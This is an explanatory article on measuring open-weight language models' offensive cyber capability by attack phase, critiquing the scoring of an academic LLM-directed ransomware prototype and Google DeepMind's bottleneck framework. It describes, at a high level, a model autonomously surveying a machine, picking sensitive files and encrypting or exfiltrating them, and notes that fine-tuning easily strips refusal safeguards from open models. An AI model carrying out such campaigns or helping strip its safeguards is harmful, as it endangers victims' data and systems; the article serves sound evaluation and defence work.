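# Measuring the offensive cyber capability of open language models by attack phase

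## Attack phases, working components and coherent campaigns

Phase-by-phase evaluation measures how much of a cyberattack a language model can carry out. Evaluators divide an attack into phases, each with its own aim, such as reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) or exfiltration (taking data out of it). They give the model tasks from each phase and score its output. A component is one piece of code or text that the model generates for a single phase or task. A campaign is the whole sequence of phases against one target. Evaluators want to know whether each component works and whether the components fit together into one attack, since a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

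### Why open weights change the test

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People often loosely call such models open source, but most releases leave out the training pipeline and the data, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through an interface.

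Much of a hosted model's safety depends on that interface. The developer can screen requests and answers, watch for abuse and withdraw a model that turns out badly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this episode with OpenAI's release of the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, because the copies on other people's machines would have kept working even if it had stopped distributing the file.

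For measurement, alteration matters even more than recall. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can switch off any filter supplied with it. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Developers train both open and hosted models to refuse harmful requests, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* such safeguards are much easier to remove from open ones. Researchers have devised training methods to make open models resist this removal, but fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples can undo those methods, according to the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Not every user needs the skill to remove safeguards, because one competent team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else. However, Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors,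 because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune.

It follows that the two kinds of model call for different tests. For a hosted model, evaluators can reasonably test the system as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want them to estimate the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights after modifying them. Ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on that quantity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* contains the same demand: a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include its behaviour after malicious fine-tuning. Published practice is well behind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten heavily downloaded model families from 2025, one from each of ten organisations, and found an evaluation of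 this kind for only one, gpt-oss. (They caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them.)

Openness also makes some of the evaluator's work easier. Outside researchers can repeat a published test on the same weights, with the same tools an attacker would have. They may not be able to repeat a test on a hosted model, because the developer can replace the model between tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

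### Two ways of dividing an attack

Most evaluators borrow their phases from one of two schemes, both of which security researchers built for defenders. The older comes from three researchers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. American military doctrine already had a "kill chain" for engaging a target: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Hutchins and colleagues drew up a chain for computer intrusions, with seven stages in a fixed order:

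1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines code that exploits a weakness with a program for remote access, and packs both into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target's environment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code starts to run, through a flaw in software or through a user's mistake.
5. Installation: the attacker gains a lasting foothold on the machine.
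6. Command and control: the machine opens a channel through which the attacker can direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, typically stealing data.

The stages form a chain, so a failure at any one of them stops the whole attack. Hutchins and colleagues found this encouraging for defenders, who need to block only one stage. It is also a reason not to score a model by adding up its successes, because a model that does well at six stages has not completed an attack if it fails at the seventh.

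That reasoning applies only to a single attempt, but the intruders whom Hutchins and colleagues studied tried repeatedly, adjusting each time. It also assumes that nothing else completes the phase where a model fails, though a person or an ordinary program can. Hutchins and colleagues noted that attackers were already typically using an automated tool for weaponization.

The other scheme is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit research organisation MITRE began in 2013. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) sets out its design, which has two main levels. A tactic is an attacker's short-term goal, and a technique is a way of reaching it. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and sending a chosen employee a malicious attachment is a technique for doing so. One technique can serve several tactics. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*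 defines procedures, a lower level, as the specific ways in which attackers have carried out a technique.

When MITRE first published the catalogue in 2015, it held 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The current version for business networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* of October 2026.

ATT&CK differs from the Lockheed Martin chain in order and level of detail. Its tactics have no fixed sequence, and an intrusion need not include them all. Strom and colleagues wanted more detail because a few broad stages are little help in describing what an attacker does on a machine or what traces those actions leave. For example, Hutchins and colleagues put gathering data, extracting it and moving to other machines under the chain's last stage, whereas MITRE lists collection, exfiltration and lateral movement as separate tactics. A model that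 can gather the right files but cannot get them out has therefore failed a stage on the seven-stage chain, but has passed one tactic and failed another on ATT&CK. A bare count of "phases passed" means very little unless the reader knows which scheme the evaluators used.

The edition of ATT&CK used can also matter. The earliest version treated collection as part of exfiltration. In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (recorded in that month's *Updates*), so a "defense evasion" score from 2025 has no exact counterpart in the current catalogue.

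Another limitation of ATT&CK is that it draws mostly on publicly reported incidents, and its makers acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. An evaluation that covered every technique in the catalogue would still cover only publicly reported techniques and some that security researchers had demonstrated.

### Fidelity and coherence

Fidelity is the measured degree to which a component meets its specification. Coherence is the degree to which later steps correctly use the results of earlier ones and keep to a single goal. The phrase "quantitative fidelity and qualitative coherence" appears in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), a study of ransomware directed by a language model.

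Components that work separately can fail when combined, as a harmless example shows. A small firm wants a script that backs up its Accounts folder to an external disk every night, and a model writes it in three parts. The first part takes the name of a folder and copies its files, the second compares the folder with its copy, and the third emails the result to the owner. Each part works when tested separately. But when the parts run together, the first receives the name of a different folder, Documents. The second compares Documents with its copy and finds that they match, so the owner gets an email confirming that the accounts are safe, even though the disk contains no copy of them.

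Every component in that script has high fidelity, but the script is incoherent. A script can also be coherent but have a low-fidelity component, as when all three parts point to Accounts but the copying part writes empty files.

An evaluator can measure fidelity by running the generated routine on a folder whose contents are known in advance (the ground truth) and counting the files that arrive intact. If the folder holds 200 files and 190 arrive intact, the routine has copied 95% of what it should have. Reading the code is less reliable. Generated code often has sensible names, tidy comments and a familiar structure, but it may still skip every file in a subfolder, and a reader can miss that. It may also skip those files without producing an error message, so an error-free run doesn't show that the copy is complete.

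Fluent text and completion can both be mistaken for coherence. The owner's email was clear and courteous but wrong, and an evaluator who graded only the email would have given the script full marks. The script also reached its last line, so a record of whether it finished would have shown only that it did. A run can even produce the right result by luck. If the copying part ignores the name it receives and always copies a folder called Accounts, tonight's backup will succeed, and the fault will appear only when the firm renames the folder. A coherent run can also fail to finish, for instance because the disk is full. To judge coherence, an evaluator therefore has to look at what passes from one step to the next, which usually means recording every step.

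Whether a failure counts against fidelity or coherence depends on the specification. The copying part passed its test because its specification was "copy the folder you are given". If it had been "copy Accounts", the same mistake would count against fidelity. Two teams could therefore classify the same failure differently without either being careless, so readers need to see the specifications to compare the teams' scores.

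### Capability, willingness and uplift

A score can measure at least three things. Capability is what a model can do, willingness is whether it complies with requests, and uplift is how much more a person can achieve with it than without it.

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so refusals make capability hard to measure. Suppose a model gets ten tasks, completes four, fails two and refuses four. Its success rate is 40% of all tasks, or 67% of the tasks it attempted. Neither figure measures its capability, because nobody knows how it would have done on the four it refused, and those may have been the hard ones. The 40% is still informative for a hosted model, whose users also encounter the refusals, but it is a poor guide to the worst case for an open-weight model, because a user can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues estimate that people have already fine-tuned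 thousands of open text models to disable safeguards.

Measuring uplift requires comparing how people perform with and without the model, so testing the model alone is not enough. If eight in ten office workers can set up a working backup with a free program, and nine in ten can do it with a model's help, the uplift is one worker in ten, even if the model writes flawless backup scripts every time. A model that never finishes the job on its own may still save an expert several days.

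Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, distinguish two forms of uplift in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Capability uplift puts sophisticated attacks within reach of more people, and throughput uplift lets attackers work faster or on a larger scale. In their tests, a Gemini model that has since been superseded solved 11 of 50 security challenges, and they judged that models mainly offered attackers speed and scale. That judgment may well have been right for early 2025, but it is an inference, because the tests measured the model's capability and did not compare people working with and without it.

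How much a release matters can also depend on the comparison. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and available elsewhere. They also concede that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with this baseline. Without that comparison, a high phase score does not show whether the model provides uplift.

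### Who uses the results

Developers use these measurements to decide whether to publish a model's weights, which they cannot withdraw once published. Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore propose that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one. They sort models into three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. Their example of staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. By the company's own account, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, the company then widened access through an interface, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

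Government institutes have a different interest, since they have no product to launch and must deal with models from many outside developers. Rodriguez and colleagues name the UK's AI Security Institute among the public bodies concerned with such risks. Four of Casper's co-authors list the institute as an affiliation, and its 2025 overview of safeguards for open models covers tests of tampered models.

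Dividing attacks into phases is most useful to defenders. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that a company cannot tell from a high score on a reverse-engineering exercise (working out what a program does without its source code) which protection to buy or which procedure to change. A score tied to a phase is more helpful for these decisions. Hutchins and colleagues had already drawn up a table that lists ways to detect, block or slow an intruder at each stage of their chain. If an evaluation shows that models have made one stage much easier for attackers, a defender can check that row of the table to see which defenses are missing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators had concentrated on the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and that few had tested reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where models showed significant potential.

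## The 2025 ransomware study, phase by phase

*Ransomware 3.0*, by Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, is the source of the phrase about fidelity and coherence. It is a good worked example because it covers a whole sequence of phases and reports a score for each task. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. In August 2025 the New York University team described a prototype that relies on an open-weight model to write code and make decisions during the attack. They ran it on isolated test machines to find out whether such an attack was feasible, how good the model's decisions were, and what traces it left for defenders to find.

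The 2025 study's scores are out of date, so a weak result in it is no guide to what open models can do today. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two newer open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, do about as well on its cyber evaluations as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. The study's scoring methods are still worth examining, partly because some of the published numbers contradict each other.

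### Four phases on three machines

The test starts with the malware already running on the victim's machine. The prototype does not break in, gain higher privileges, spread to other machines or establish a lasting foothold, so most of the Lockheed Martin chain falls outside the study. The team divided what remained into four phases:

- Reconnaissance: the model finds out what kind of machine it is on, then lists the files in the user's home folder.
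- Leverage: it picks out the files that look sensitive and reads them.
- Launch: it chooses among three harmful actions (copying the files out, encrypting them or destroying them) and carries out its choice.
- Notify: it writes the ransom note.

No person intervened during a run. Where a task needed code, the model wrote it, the scaffold ran it, and the model judged from the log whether it had worked. If it had failed, the model used the feedback to try again. The model gave a single answer each for picking files, choosing an action and writing the note, and nothing checked those answers during the run.

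The team tested two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three environments. These were a virtual personal computer running Windows, a virtual company server running Linux, and a small Linux board that stood in for an industrial controller. For each run, the team loaded the machine with 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones drawn at random from a pool made for that environment. These might include a tax return and a list of social security numbers on the personal computer; cloud access keys and staff records on the server; and a firmware update and safety interlock settings on the controller. The rest were ordinary files, such as presentations and manuals. The team scored the model's choices against the ten sensitive files.

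The number of runs is less clear. The team give a total of 30, ten for each environment, but that cannot cover both models. Splitting 30 runs equally would give each model five in each environment, and five runs can only produce success rates in steps of 20%. The published rates include 10%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the team describe the smaller model's 80% encryption score as eight successful runs. This points to ten runs for each model in each environment, or 60 in total, probably with both models working through the same 30 sets of files.

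With only ten runs, each run changes the score by ten points, so the difference between 90% and 100% is a single failure. Even ten successes out of ten are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 70%. The team also found that no two pieces of generated code were identical across all their experiments, which makes any one run a poor predictor of the next.

### What the two models achieved

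The team scored every task by the share of runs that succeeded. For three phases, they also counted files, which gives a finer measure. The table shows both kinds of score as percentages, and "PC" refers to the personal computer.

| Task and measure | 20B, PC | 20B, server | 20B, controller | 120B, PC | 120B, server | 120B, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the machine: runs | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
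| List the files: runs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| List the files: share of planted files listed | 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Pick sensitive files: runs | 70 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Pick sensitive files: share of the ten found | 78 | 72 | 38 | 83 | 78 | 48 |
| Read the chosen files: runs | 90 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Choose an action: runs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
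| Carry out the action: runs | 50 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Carry out the action: share of chosen files | 86 | 90 | 93 | 91 | 98 | 100 |
| Write the note: runs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both models listed about 98% of the files on the machines but had more trouble picking out the sensitive ones. Across the three environments, the smaller model found an average of 63% of the sensitive files and the larger found 69%. The team remark that six or seven files out of ten may be enough to do damage. On the controller, however, the smaller model found only 38% and the larger 48%.

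The team suggest that the models have more knowledge of private information than of industrial equipment. A password list is easy to identify as sensitive from its name, but a configuration file may look unimportant even if the machine cannot run safely without it. To recognise that such a file matters, a model may have to reason about the equipment or read the file. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it, which they could have done, for example, by planting private files on the controller.

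The larger model found slightly more sensitive files in all three environments. Each environment had ten runs with ten sensitive files per run, so the percentages correspond to 209 of 300 files for the larger model and 188 for the smaller. If each file counted as an independent trial, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the models on matching sets of files could be more precise, but the team did not publish that comparison.

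After choosing its files, the smaller model acted successfully on 90% of them, and the larger model on 96%.

The order of the two models reversed when they had to read the files. The smaller model succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, while the larger one succeeded in only 10% to 40%. Most of the larger model's failures were refusals, and the team did not try to remove or bypass either model's safeguards, so its low score reflects those refusals more than its capability.

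Refusals also distort the measures of effort. The team counted the tries each task took and the tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it used. The larger model generally used fewer tokens, but it used a great many on reading files, where it refused repeatedly and produced nothing usable. The smaller model used many of its tokens on encryption, where it had trouble structuring the code. A high token count can therefore mean either that a model refused a task or that it struggled with it. The team ran the two models on different hardware, so their running times are not comparable.

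### Choosing and carrying out an action

Both models scored 100% for choosing an action. The team counted a choice as correct if it matched the action they had assigned to that environment: copying files out of the personal computer, encrypting files on the server, or destroying files on the controller. In one server run, the smaller model chose to copy files out as well as encrypt them. The team called this an exception to an otherwise perfect record but still reported a score of 100%, so they either counted the extra choice as correct or left it out.

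Each environment had its own action, so the scores for the actions do not separate the difficulty of the action from that of the machine. Copying files out had the lowest success rates, at 50% and 70% of runs. That may be because copying out is harder than encrypting or destroying, or because the models performed worse on a Windows computer. Apart from the one exceptional server run, the models tried copying files out only on that computer. An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations by having the models attempt all three actions on all three machines, which would take three times as many runs.

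When the model's code failed to copy files out, the scaffold could fall back on a routine that the researchers had written. The published scores do not separate files that the model's code transferred from any that the fallback transferred, so they describe the whole prototype better than the model alone.

The team also give an overall success rate of 65% for copying out, which does not follow from their table. The two models' rates on the personal computer average 60%. Including the exceptional server run gives 13 successes in 21 attempts, or 62%. A rate of 65% would be 13 successes in 20 attempts, so the team may have counted the extra success but not the extra attempt. The difference is small, but it shows how one unplanned action by a model can make it unclear how many attempts to count.

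The success rate can also differ depending on whether it is counted by run or by file. The smaller model's copying succeeded in half of its runs, but on 86% of the files it had chosen. The team explain that copying sometimes failed to read or transfer some of the files. A run that copies nine files out of ten may count as a failure by run but as 90% successful by file, and neither rate shows whether an attacker got the one file they wanted.

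### Success rates that the file counts contradict

The most serious discrepancy is between two figures for the sensitive files, which cannot both be right under the team's definition of the leverage phase. That definition requires a model to identify all ten files. The larger model's success rate for picking files on the controller is 100%, which would mean it found all ten files in each of its ten runs, but its file count on the same machine is 48%.

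Several other pairs of figures conflict in the same way. On the personal computer, the larger model succeeded in 100% of runs but found only 83% of files. On the server, it succeeded in 90% of runs, which would require at least 90 of the 100 files, but it found 78. The smaller model's 70% success rate would require at least 70 files. It found enough on the personal computer (78) and the server (72), but only 38 on the controller. The reported figures therefore cannot fit the definition for four of the six combinations of model and machine.

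The team describe in detail one run with the larger model on the server. The model found nine of the ten sensitive files, so it should have failed the task of picking files under the rule that required all ten. But the team say that reading the files was the only task that failed in that run. The most likely explanation is that a run passed the picking task if the model produced a usable list of files, even an incomplete one.

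The scores for reading files support the same conclusion. The smaller model succeeded at finding the files in 70% of runs but at reading them in 90% to 100%. This would be impossible if success at reading required finding all ten files first, so the team must have scored reading on whatever files the model had listed.

If that is what happened, the 100% still means that the model reliably gave the next task something to work on, but not that it recognised every sensitive file, or even half of them. The file counts are a better measure of how well the models chose files.

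A milder version of the problem affects the file-listing task. Both models passed the task in every run, although they missed 1% or 2% of the files, which would be four or eight files on a machine with 400. The coverage figure does not show whether the missed files were all unimportant or included one that holds passwords.

### An accuracy score without false positives

The team's "accuracy" in identifying sensitive files is usually called recall, the share of the sensitive files that the model found. Recall does not account for harmless files that the model also picked. The team did not publish a figure for precision, the share of the model's picks that were sensitive.

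The omission matters because a model can raise its recall by choosing more files. Suppose a machine holds 300 files, ten of them sensitive. A model that lists seven files, all sensitive, has a recall of 70% and a precision of 100%. A model that lists 70 files, seven of them sensitive, has the same recall but a precision of 10%. A model that lists all 300 has a recall of 100% without distinguishing sensitive files from the rest. On the study's main measure, the third model would score highest and the first two would tie.

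In the run that the team describes in detail, the larger gpt-oss model identified nine sensitive files and then encrypted "all 9 identified files", so its list apparently contained only those files. There is no sign that either gpt-oss model listed everything, but this was one of about 60 runs, and the smaller model may have behaved differently.

The same gap affects the follow-through score. The team make clear that the score's denominator is the number of files on the model's own list, not the ten planted files. A model that lists 14 files, half of them harmless, and acts successfully on all 14 scores 100%. The score is a reasonable measure of whether a model finishes what it starts, but it doesn't measure how much sensitive material the attack reached. Multiplying it by recall gives that quantity only if the action works equally well on sensitive and harmless files.

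Precision also matters for one of the study's conclusions for defenders. The team recorded the server's processor, disk, network and operating system activity, and found fewer of the signs that ransomware usually leaves. They attribute this to the model concentrating on a few valuable files. Readers cannot tell how far that explanation holds beyond the recorded run without knowing how many files the models typically selected.

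### Encryption that ran but was wrong

For encryption, the team checked that the code ran and also compared it with the reference version of the published cipher named in the task. The larger model's code was always correct. The smaller model's code passed the first check in eight runs but matched the reference in only one of them.

Most of the errors were small, such as reversing the bytes of a number. Such errors are easy to miss because wrongly encrypted data looks as scrambled as correctly encrypted data. The owner cannot open the file in either case, and a log records a completed run. The model made these errors even though it did not need to recall the cipher from memory, since the task description outlined the algorithm.

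The smaller model's score on the server therefore depends heavily on how the task is specified. It made the files unreadable in eight of ten runs but applied the named cipher in only one. The larger model scored 90% by both standards, so the stricter standard widens the gap between the models from 10 points to 80.

Which standard is better depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the owner of a file without a backup, the damage is much the same. But a ransom demand depends on the attacker being able to restore the files, and the errors varied in how they affected this. The team expect that decryption could account for most of them, but in rare cases an error might leave the encryption weak or the data unrecoverable. They conclude that this task needs a model like the larger one. In their closing summary, they omit this caution and write that payloads "execute with strong fidelity"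 and that modest open-weight models are enough to make such attacks viable.

The team published no comparable check for the other two actions. For example, they do not report comparing the copied files with the originals or trying to recover the destroyed ones. The encryption result gives some reason to suspect that stricter tests would lower the scores for these actions too, although copying a file is much simpler than implementing a cipher and leaves less room for an unnoticed mistake.

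### Every note passed

The evidence for coherence comes mainly from the ransom notes. The team judged them qualitatively and passed every one, for both models in all three environments. The team reports that a typical note contained an opening addressed to the victim, a statement of what had happened, a list of sensitive files with their significance, and next steps. They do not say which of these a note needed in order to pass, how they checked its claims against the record of the run, or how many people judged it.

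In their general results, the team say that both models consistently produced personalised notes with correct information from the attack, but their detailed account of the server run contradicts this. In that run, the larger model refused to read the files whose contents it needed for the note, so, as the team acknowledge, the note was not personalised.

This may have happened often. The larger model failed to read the files in 23 of 30 runs (eight on the personal computer, nine on the server and six on the controller). If the failure had the same effect each time, about three quarters of the larger model's notes lacked information from inside the files, and all of them passed. Some may still have seemed personal, because the model knew the user's name and the file names from earlier tasks. Without a rubric, readers can't tell whether "personalised" meant that a note used the victim's name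 or drew on what the attack had found.

A perfect score in every condition also gives the evaluator no way to compare the conditions. The notes might all have been excellent, or the standard might have been so low that any fluent letter would meet it. A score that stays at 100% when an input is removed from the task does not seem to measure that input.

The same server run shows that a failed task need not stop a campaign. After the refusal, the prototype chose an action and encrypted the nine files using the list it had made earlier. The team take this as evidence that the prototype had orchestrated the entire campaign. It reached the end, but left one task undone and produced a poorer note as a result. The published scores do not include the share of runs in which every task succeeded, and readers cannot calculate it from the separate phase scores.

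### Three more runs in 2026

The team used the design again in March 2026 in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026), where they still cited the original study as a preprint. They tested a defence that hides identifying marks in documents so that a filter can recognise a stolen document before it reaches a language model. They ran a similar prototype three times with the 20-billion-parameter model, once without the defence and twice with it. The machine held 288 files, ten of which represented sensitive files.

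The undefended run completed every task, including reading the files, in about three minutes. In both defended runs, the filter caught a marked document when the malware submitted it for analysis, then cut off access to the model before any encryption began. The defence depends on someone who controls the route to the model, either the company that hosts it or an organisation that filters its own traffic. The researchers hosted an open-weight model themselves and put their own filter in front of it.

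Three runs are too few to revise the 2025 scores, but they do show how many tries the model needed to succeed. Raz and colleagues allowed up to ten tries for each phase. In the undefended run, the model needed two tries to read the files and three to encrypt them. It described the machine on the first try in two of the runs and on the fifth in the other. In 2025, the team had found that this task rarely took more than one try.

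If the earlier study had a similar limit, its success rates measure success within several tries, which can be much higher than success on the first. A model that succeeds on only one try in five, with each try independent, will succeed at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the model receives feedback after each failure and so real retries are not independent. To interpret a score of 90%, a reader still needs to know how many tries the model had. An attacker may not mind a few failed attempts, but each one takes time and gives a defender another chance to notice.

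The 2026 paper also divides almost the same work into seven phases instead of the 2025 study's four, because it treats each task as a separate phase. A model that describes the machine, lists its files and then fails has completed one of four phases under the 2025 scheme and two of seven under the 2026 scheme.

Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancies in the 2025 scores by checking the runs. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, lead author Md Raz says the team withheld many of the materials for evaluating the prototype, including scripts, requests to the model and recordings of its behaviour, because it feared attackers would use them. (The security company ESET (2025) gave the name PromptLock to samples of the prototype before it learned of their academic origin.) The precaution is reasonable for working ransomware, but the team could still have published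 harmless records of the scoring, such as the number of files on each list, the number of tries at each task and the criteria for passing a note.

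## Dividing an attack into phases to test

The New York University team split almost the same attack into four phases in 2025 and seven in 2026, and both divisions are reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that threat models for AI often use the Lockheed Martin chain to follow an attack's progress and ATT&CK to map its techniques. Neither of these standard schemes determines which phases to test, how many tests each should get, or how much a success is worth. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for making those choices.

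### From recorded attacks to typical chains

The team began with over 12,000 recorded instances of people using AI in cyberattacks, or trying to, across more than 20 countries. They combined these with data on real break-ins and a public database of major incidents, and drew up seven typical attack chains:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware, such as ransomware and worms
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
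- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants a malicious script in a web page

The team favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for a team looking for dangerous uses of AI, but it means an average over the seven chains would probably overstate how much AI helps attackers in general. The chains also overlap. For example, the team's examples of phishing include a ransomware attack.

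The misuse records are biased toward hosted models. They include what known hacking groups did with Gemini, which Google hosts and can monitor, but nobody has an equivalent record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

### Finding the expensive phases

The team then looked for bottlenecks, the phases that take attackers the most effort. A model changes little by making an already easy phase easier.

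Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen high-impact attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, they estimated direct expenses and the number of days that a median-skilled Google expert would need without AI. The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

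| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The team do not fully explain these columns. The shares add up to about 100%, and the exploitation share is below the 10% line, so they are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, not just those where the phase was a bottleneck.

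Removing SolarWinds alone lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500. Most of the estimates also rest on very few people. Two experts estimated seven of the attacks, and only one estimated each of the other six, with comments from a second expert.

Whether or not the team intended it, the 10% line corresponds to a threshold in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a later family of models. The report defines one critical level of capability as cutting the overall cost of a high-impact attack by at least a factor of ten. If a phase takes more than 10% of the cost and a model does nothing to reduce it, a tenfold cut is impossible, even if every other phase costs nothing.

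However, whether a phase counts as a bottleneck depends on how finely the evaluator divides the attack. If an attack's cost were spread evenly over seven phases, each would account for about 14% of it, and all seven would be bottlenecks. If the same cost were spread evenly over ATT&CK's fifteen tactics, each would account for less than 7%, and none would be.

The cost shares also assume that the attacker is a Google expert. A phase that takes this expert a day might stop a novice altogether, so the shares are better suited to judging throughput uplift than capability uplift. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state such assumptions, including how skilled the attacker is.

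### From bottlenecks to scores

The team tested the model on 50 challenges from a private library belonging to the company Pattern Labs, so the model was less likely to have seen them in training. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge, and it passed if the text appeared in a command, a command's output or the model's answer.

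The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved both of the simplest challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. That makes 11 of 50, or 22%, but the figure depends heavily on the mix of difficulty levels. Weighting the four levels equally would give 43%.

The team also grouped the results by skill. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. If each challenge belonged to one group, the only counts that fit these rates and the total are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The scores for information gathering and exploitation are therefore based on one solved challenge each. They only weakly support the team's conclusion that models showed significant potential in reconnaissance, though the evidence for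 evasion is stronger.

The last step is to estimate how much the model would save an attacker. The team proposed measuring how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They planned to combine these into a "cost differential score", but for Gemini they published a heat map of potential savings by phase, without a numerical score. The map covers six of the seven chains, leaving out cross-site scripting, which is also missing from the list of bottlenecks.

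A high success rate in a phase does not necessarily mean a large saving. Rodriguez and colleagues linked Gemini's best skill, operational security, mainly to installation and to command and control, which together account for under 10% of the average cost in the experts' estimates. A model that halved the cost of weaponization would save an attacker 18%, more than one that did both of those phases at no cost.

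The model also costs money to run, and somebody may have to check its work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) therefore compares security agents by what they achieve at a given cost, rather than by their best success rate alone.

Another approach is to estimate a model's effect on each step instead of measuring it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a language model analyses what skills a benchmark task requires, then estimates how a model with those skills would affect each step of an attack. This can produce figures for steps that are hard to test, but they are forecasts and need checking against real results.

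### Later versions of the DeepMind tests

Google has since turned the framework into a benchmark called "key skills", which it regularly runs on its models. The version in *Gemini 2.5* had 48 challenges covering reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security. The results passed Google's alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning that a model may be approaching the critical level.

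For the next generation of models, Google added a second set of 13 challenges, which simulate whole attacks and cover all seven chains. The older set tests individual bottleneck tasks. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of the 13 new ones end to end.

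Google also designed the new challenges to be harder and more realistic, so the contrast does not isolate the difficulty of joining phases together. The 11 successes need careful interpretation too, because Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one worked. In two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut, although Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved both properly.

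*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported a similar gap a few months earlier. Even the most skilled models in its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, failed simulations of a complete attack chain.

By the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had also redefined the critical level. It now depends on how much additional severe harm a model could be expected to cause, so an estimate of cost saved is no longer enough to show whether a model has reached it. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a further increase in cyber capability that still fell short of the critical level, but gave no challenge counts. With running costs taken into account, the model performed considerably worse in its slower "Deep Think" mode than without it.

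### The case for phases

Google's two sets of challenges show why phase tests are useful even to an evaluator who cares about whole attacks. The evaluator can't tell from a score of 0 out of 13 whether the model failed at the first step or the last. If the model never gets into a network, the evaluator learns nothing about what it could do inside. A phase test can start from a machine the evaluator has already prepared, so it can measure later skills even if the model would have failed at an earlier step.

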